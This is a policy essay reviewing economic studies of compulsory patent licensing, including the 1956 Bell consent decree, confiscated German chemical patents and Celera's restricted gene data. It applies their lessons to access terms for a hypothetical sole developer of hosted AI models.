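The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) recount in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the Defense Department relied on Bell Laboratories for military research and lobbied to keep the company whole. The Attorney General asked Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury".

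The settlement of January 1956 left Bell intact but confined it to telecommunications. Bell also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3% of all American patents in force, free of charge to almost anyone who asked. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Patents normally cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The economists compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by publication year, technology and number of earlier citations. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the Bell patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group. The increase began a year before the settlement, probably because companies already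 expected one.

Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the settlement. Their citations of Bell's patents did not increase. This makes it less likely that Bell's technology simply became more useful in the mid-1950s.

Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%. Those of other companies rose by 6%, which could be chance. Before the settlement, Bell usually charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales. It gave better rates to companies that offered their own patents in return, but start-ups had few to offer.

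Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many patents never lead to a product. The effect was also modest in absolute terms, at roughly 1,000 extra citations for all of Bell's patents. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, a figure that assumes nobody would have made these inventions without the free licences.

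### Why the telephone industry did not benefit

About 42% of Bell's patents were mainly useful for telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Follow-on invention did not measurably increase in that market. Almost all the extra citations came from other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

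The likely reason is that Bell still controlled the customers. A company could now make Bell's telephones without paying for the patents, but Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries, Bell supplied technology but did not sell products, and the settlement barred it from starting to sell them.

This explanation assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped all industries equally, which is hard to check. Watzinger and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that telephone technology had run out of promising ideas, and found no sign of this in Bell's own patents. On a broader measure, the number of new patents in each field, telecommunications did gain, but only about half as much as other fields.

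If the sole developer licensed its patents for free, it would be in the same position as Bell in telephones. A company might use the patents to devise a better training method, but it could lawfully sell the method only to the developer. Member states should therefore not expect free patents to produce much competition in building models.

The effect on applications would depend on whether the developer sold applications of its own. If it did, the scan company would resemble a telephone maker that needed a connection from Western Electric's sister companies. If the treaty kept the developer out of those markets, the scan company would be closer to the firms outside telecommunications that benefited from Bell's patents. It would still be more dependent than they were, because a radio maker with a transistor licence could make its own transistors, while the scan company would need the developer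 every day.

AT&T's shares had gained about 11% relative to those of other large companies by early 1954, around the time its managers met the Attorney General to discuss ending the case. Investors seem to have thought that AT&T would give up little by opening its patents in exchange for keeping its monopoly. Member states should therefore be cautious if the sole developer offers free use of its patents in place of a duty to supply its models.

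#### Effects on Bell's own research

Bell built on its own patents slightly less after the settlement, but this decrease was about a third the size of the increase among other companies. It kept spending a steady share of its revenue on research, and shifted that research towards telecommunications. It had good reasons to continue because it could still charge for new patents and regulators allowed it to earn a return on its investment. A sole developer with regulated fees would have similar reasons to keep funding research.

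Watzinger and colleagues cite a theoretical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which forced licensing has two opposite effects. It helps companies that are behind to catch up, which increases competition, but it also shortens the time that a leader can profit from an invention. Bell sold nothing outside telecommunications, so the study measured only the first effect in other industries. It therefore doesn't show whether a firm would still pay for drug trials if it expected to lose exclusive rights to the drug.

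#### The transistor

Bell began licensing the transistor, its most important invention, in 1952. The lawsuit was still under way, and Bell's managers didn't want to draw attention to the company's power, so they offered everyone the same terms. That April, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course that included a visit to Bell's transistor factory. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance towards future royalties. In 1953 Bell cut the royalty from 5% of the transistor's price to 2%.

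From 1953, patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators received about 52% more citations. Citations did not rise much further in 1956, when the royalty fell to zero. Standard terms and technical help may therefore have mattered more than removing the remaining 2% royalty. A sole developer could publish its terms and teach firms to use its models well, even if it had to charge a modest fee.

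The 52% figure is much less reliable than the main result. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking it at face value, because ordinary patents are a poor comparison for something as exceptional as the transistor. Bell may also have shared the technology because it expected others to improve it.

### German chemistry in American hands

During the First World War, the United States confiscated American patents owned by German companies. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied how 727 of these patents affected American invention.

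The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena compared 336 subclasses that contained at least one licensed patent with about 6,900 others in the same broad areas of chemistry, using almost 129,000 patents from 1875 to 1939. After the war, American inventors patented about 20% more in the subclasses with licences than the comparison would predict.

American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena tried to correct for this by using all the confiscated patents, since the government had taken them regardless of demand, and the estimated effect became somewhat larger. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase in patenting. The result was weaker when the economists counted each patent only in its main subclass. The estimated increase from having at least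 one licence was then 8%, which could be due to chance, although subclasses with more licences still gained more.

#### Years of learning

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye, for example, came out green. The German company BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail in its patents on the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia, but it was vague about the catalysts, and American firms took almost a decade to reproduce the process.

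Even after acquiring the American patents and machinery of the German drug maker Bayer, the Winthrop Chemical Company could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the equipment.

Companies that received only the sole developer's patents could face a similar delay, and the models would probably be obsolete by the time the companies learned how to build them. A hosted model largely avoids this problem because the developer runs it and companies only have to learn how to use it.

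However, the American firms also gained experience in making the inventions themselves, which a hosted model would not provide. Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much for each licence it held as for each licence another firm held. Du Pont may have chosen fields that suited it, but the difference is consistent with companies learning by doing. Application firms would learn to use the most capable models but not to build them. The monopoly is meant to have this effect, but when it ended, few companies apart from the contractors would know how to compete.

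### How the German companies responded

Drug companies often argue that forced licences discourage invention. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) tested this by studying the German companies whose American patents had been licensed to others. Their data covered 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930, divided into 212 research fields. American firms had licensed at least one German invention in 101 of these fields.

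After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each of those fields than would be expected from the other fields, an increase of 28%. In the published version, Baten and colleagues (2017) report a 30% increase among the firms whose own inventions had been licensed.

Some of the additional patents were probably not worth much. German patent owners had to pay a renewal fee that rose over time, so they tended to drop patents with little value. The increase was only 17% among patents kept for at least five years. Firms may have filed some of the others mainly to obstruct competitors.

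Baten and colleagues suggest that the licences encouraged invention by creating new competition. Invention rose most in fields with little previous competition, where companies may have had less reason to improve their products. If that is right, the result would not apply to the sole developer, because a licence to its patents would not create a lawful competitor.

The data have some weaknesses. Patenting in the affected fields may already have been growing slightly faster before 1918, although allowing for earlier trends made the estimated effect larger. Several of the biggest companies also formed a cartel, IG Farben, at the end of 1924 and divided products among themselves. In the 2015 version, the estimated increase for the affected firms was 91% using all years but 35% using only the years up to 1924.

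The German evidence does not show that the drug firm in state A would welcome forced licences. The German companies had already made their inventions when they lost control of their American patents, and they could still patent in Germany. The drug firm, by contrast, would be deciding whether to spend $200 million on trials, knowing that several states might license the result to its competitors. Moser and Voena suggest that forced licensing may do limited harm to invention when it is a single response to an emergency. The German evidence therefore supports rare forced licences, such as during an epidemic, better than routine ones to reduce prices.

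### Restricted gene data

A company can also restrict access without a patent, as a sole developer would with a hosted model. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online within 24 hours of sequencing, but it had not yet sequenced some of the genes in Celera's draft. Until the public project caught up in 2003, Celera controlled the data on those genes by contract. Anyone could view the data, but Celera charged companies substantial fees and required them to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery.

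In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with other genes that became available in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others had led to a diagnostic test.

The public project might have reached the most promising genes first, which would make Celera look more harmful than it was. Williams therefore also examined what happened to the same genes once they became free, and whether genes that stayed under contract for longer did worse. Together, the tests suggest that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. In the published version, Williams (2013) describes these effects as persistent, although no gene stayed under contract for more than two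 years.

This does not mean that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003, so Celera may have helped scientists get the whole genome sooner. The study also can't separate the effects of fees, negotiation and delay. Companies knew the data would soon be free, so some may have started work on other genes while they waited and never come back.

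Celera's contract was similar to a reach-through royalty with no price set in advance. A company that found something valuable would have to bargain with Celera after it had already spent money on research. This is a good reason not to let a sole developer negotiate a share of each discovery case by case.

### Gene patents and other patents

Gene patents seem to have done much less harm than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment in the same genes. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than unpatented ones even before the patents, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

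One method Sampat and Williams used to study gene patents relied on differences between patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. A strict examiner may reject an application that a lenient one would grant, so whether a gene ends up with a patent depends partly on luck. They concluded that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

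Other patents appear to be more of an obstacle. Galasso and Schankerman, in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used the random assignment of judges in American patent appeals and found that citations of a patent rose by 50% on average after a court invalidated it. The size of the effect depended on how easily companies could bargain. Companies are more likely to fight in court over important patents, so opening an ordinary patent would probably have a smaller effect.

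It is not clear why gene patents and Celera's contracts had such different effects. One possible reason is that they controlled access differently. A patent makes the invention public, and a scientist can often start work and deal with the patent's owner later, if at all, whereas Celera's commercial customers had to accept its conditions before they started. The developer of a hosted AI model would have even more control than Celera had, because it could see each request and refuse to answer it. If the type of control explains the difference, the fact that gene patents were harmless gives application firms little reason to expect the same of a sole developer's control.

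### Applying the evidence to a hosted model

None of these studies measured access to AI models. Some of their findings probably apply anyway, because they depend on bargaining or access to customers. Others depend on features of patents that a hosted service lacks.

| Finding from past cases | Likely to apply to a hosted model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open access on standard terms helps small firms most | Yes | Small firms are the least able to bargain for access of any kind |
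| Access does little good if the owner controls the market for the product | Yes | The developer could favour its own applications |
| Firms need years to learn the technology | Mostly no | The developer runs the model for them |
| Licensees learn to make the technology themselves | No | The weights and training methods stay secret |
| The original owner keeps inventing | Uncertain | Bell had regulated returns and the German firms had new competitors |

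A hosted model also differs from a patent because every request uses computing power that somebody else could have used. Any number of companies could use Bell's patents at once, so free licences cost Bell only the royalties it gave up. The Bell case therefore supports simple terms and low prices, but not unlimited free use.

Bell's licensees also had more security than application firms would have. Once the settlement had opened a patent, Bell could not take it back, so a company could safely build a factory that relied on it. Application firms might lose access to the model. If that risk led them to invest less, access would produce fewer new products than the patent studies suggest.

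Member states could collect better evidence. If the sole developer received more applications for free computing power from small firms and universities than it could grant, it could choose among the qualified applicants by lottery. Economists could then compare the winners with the losers, who could still buy access at the normal price. They would need to count products, sales and successful trials as well as patents, because AI may make patents so easy to produce that their number is no longer a good measure of innovation.
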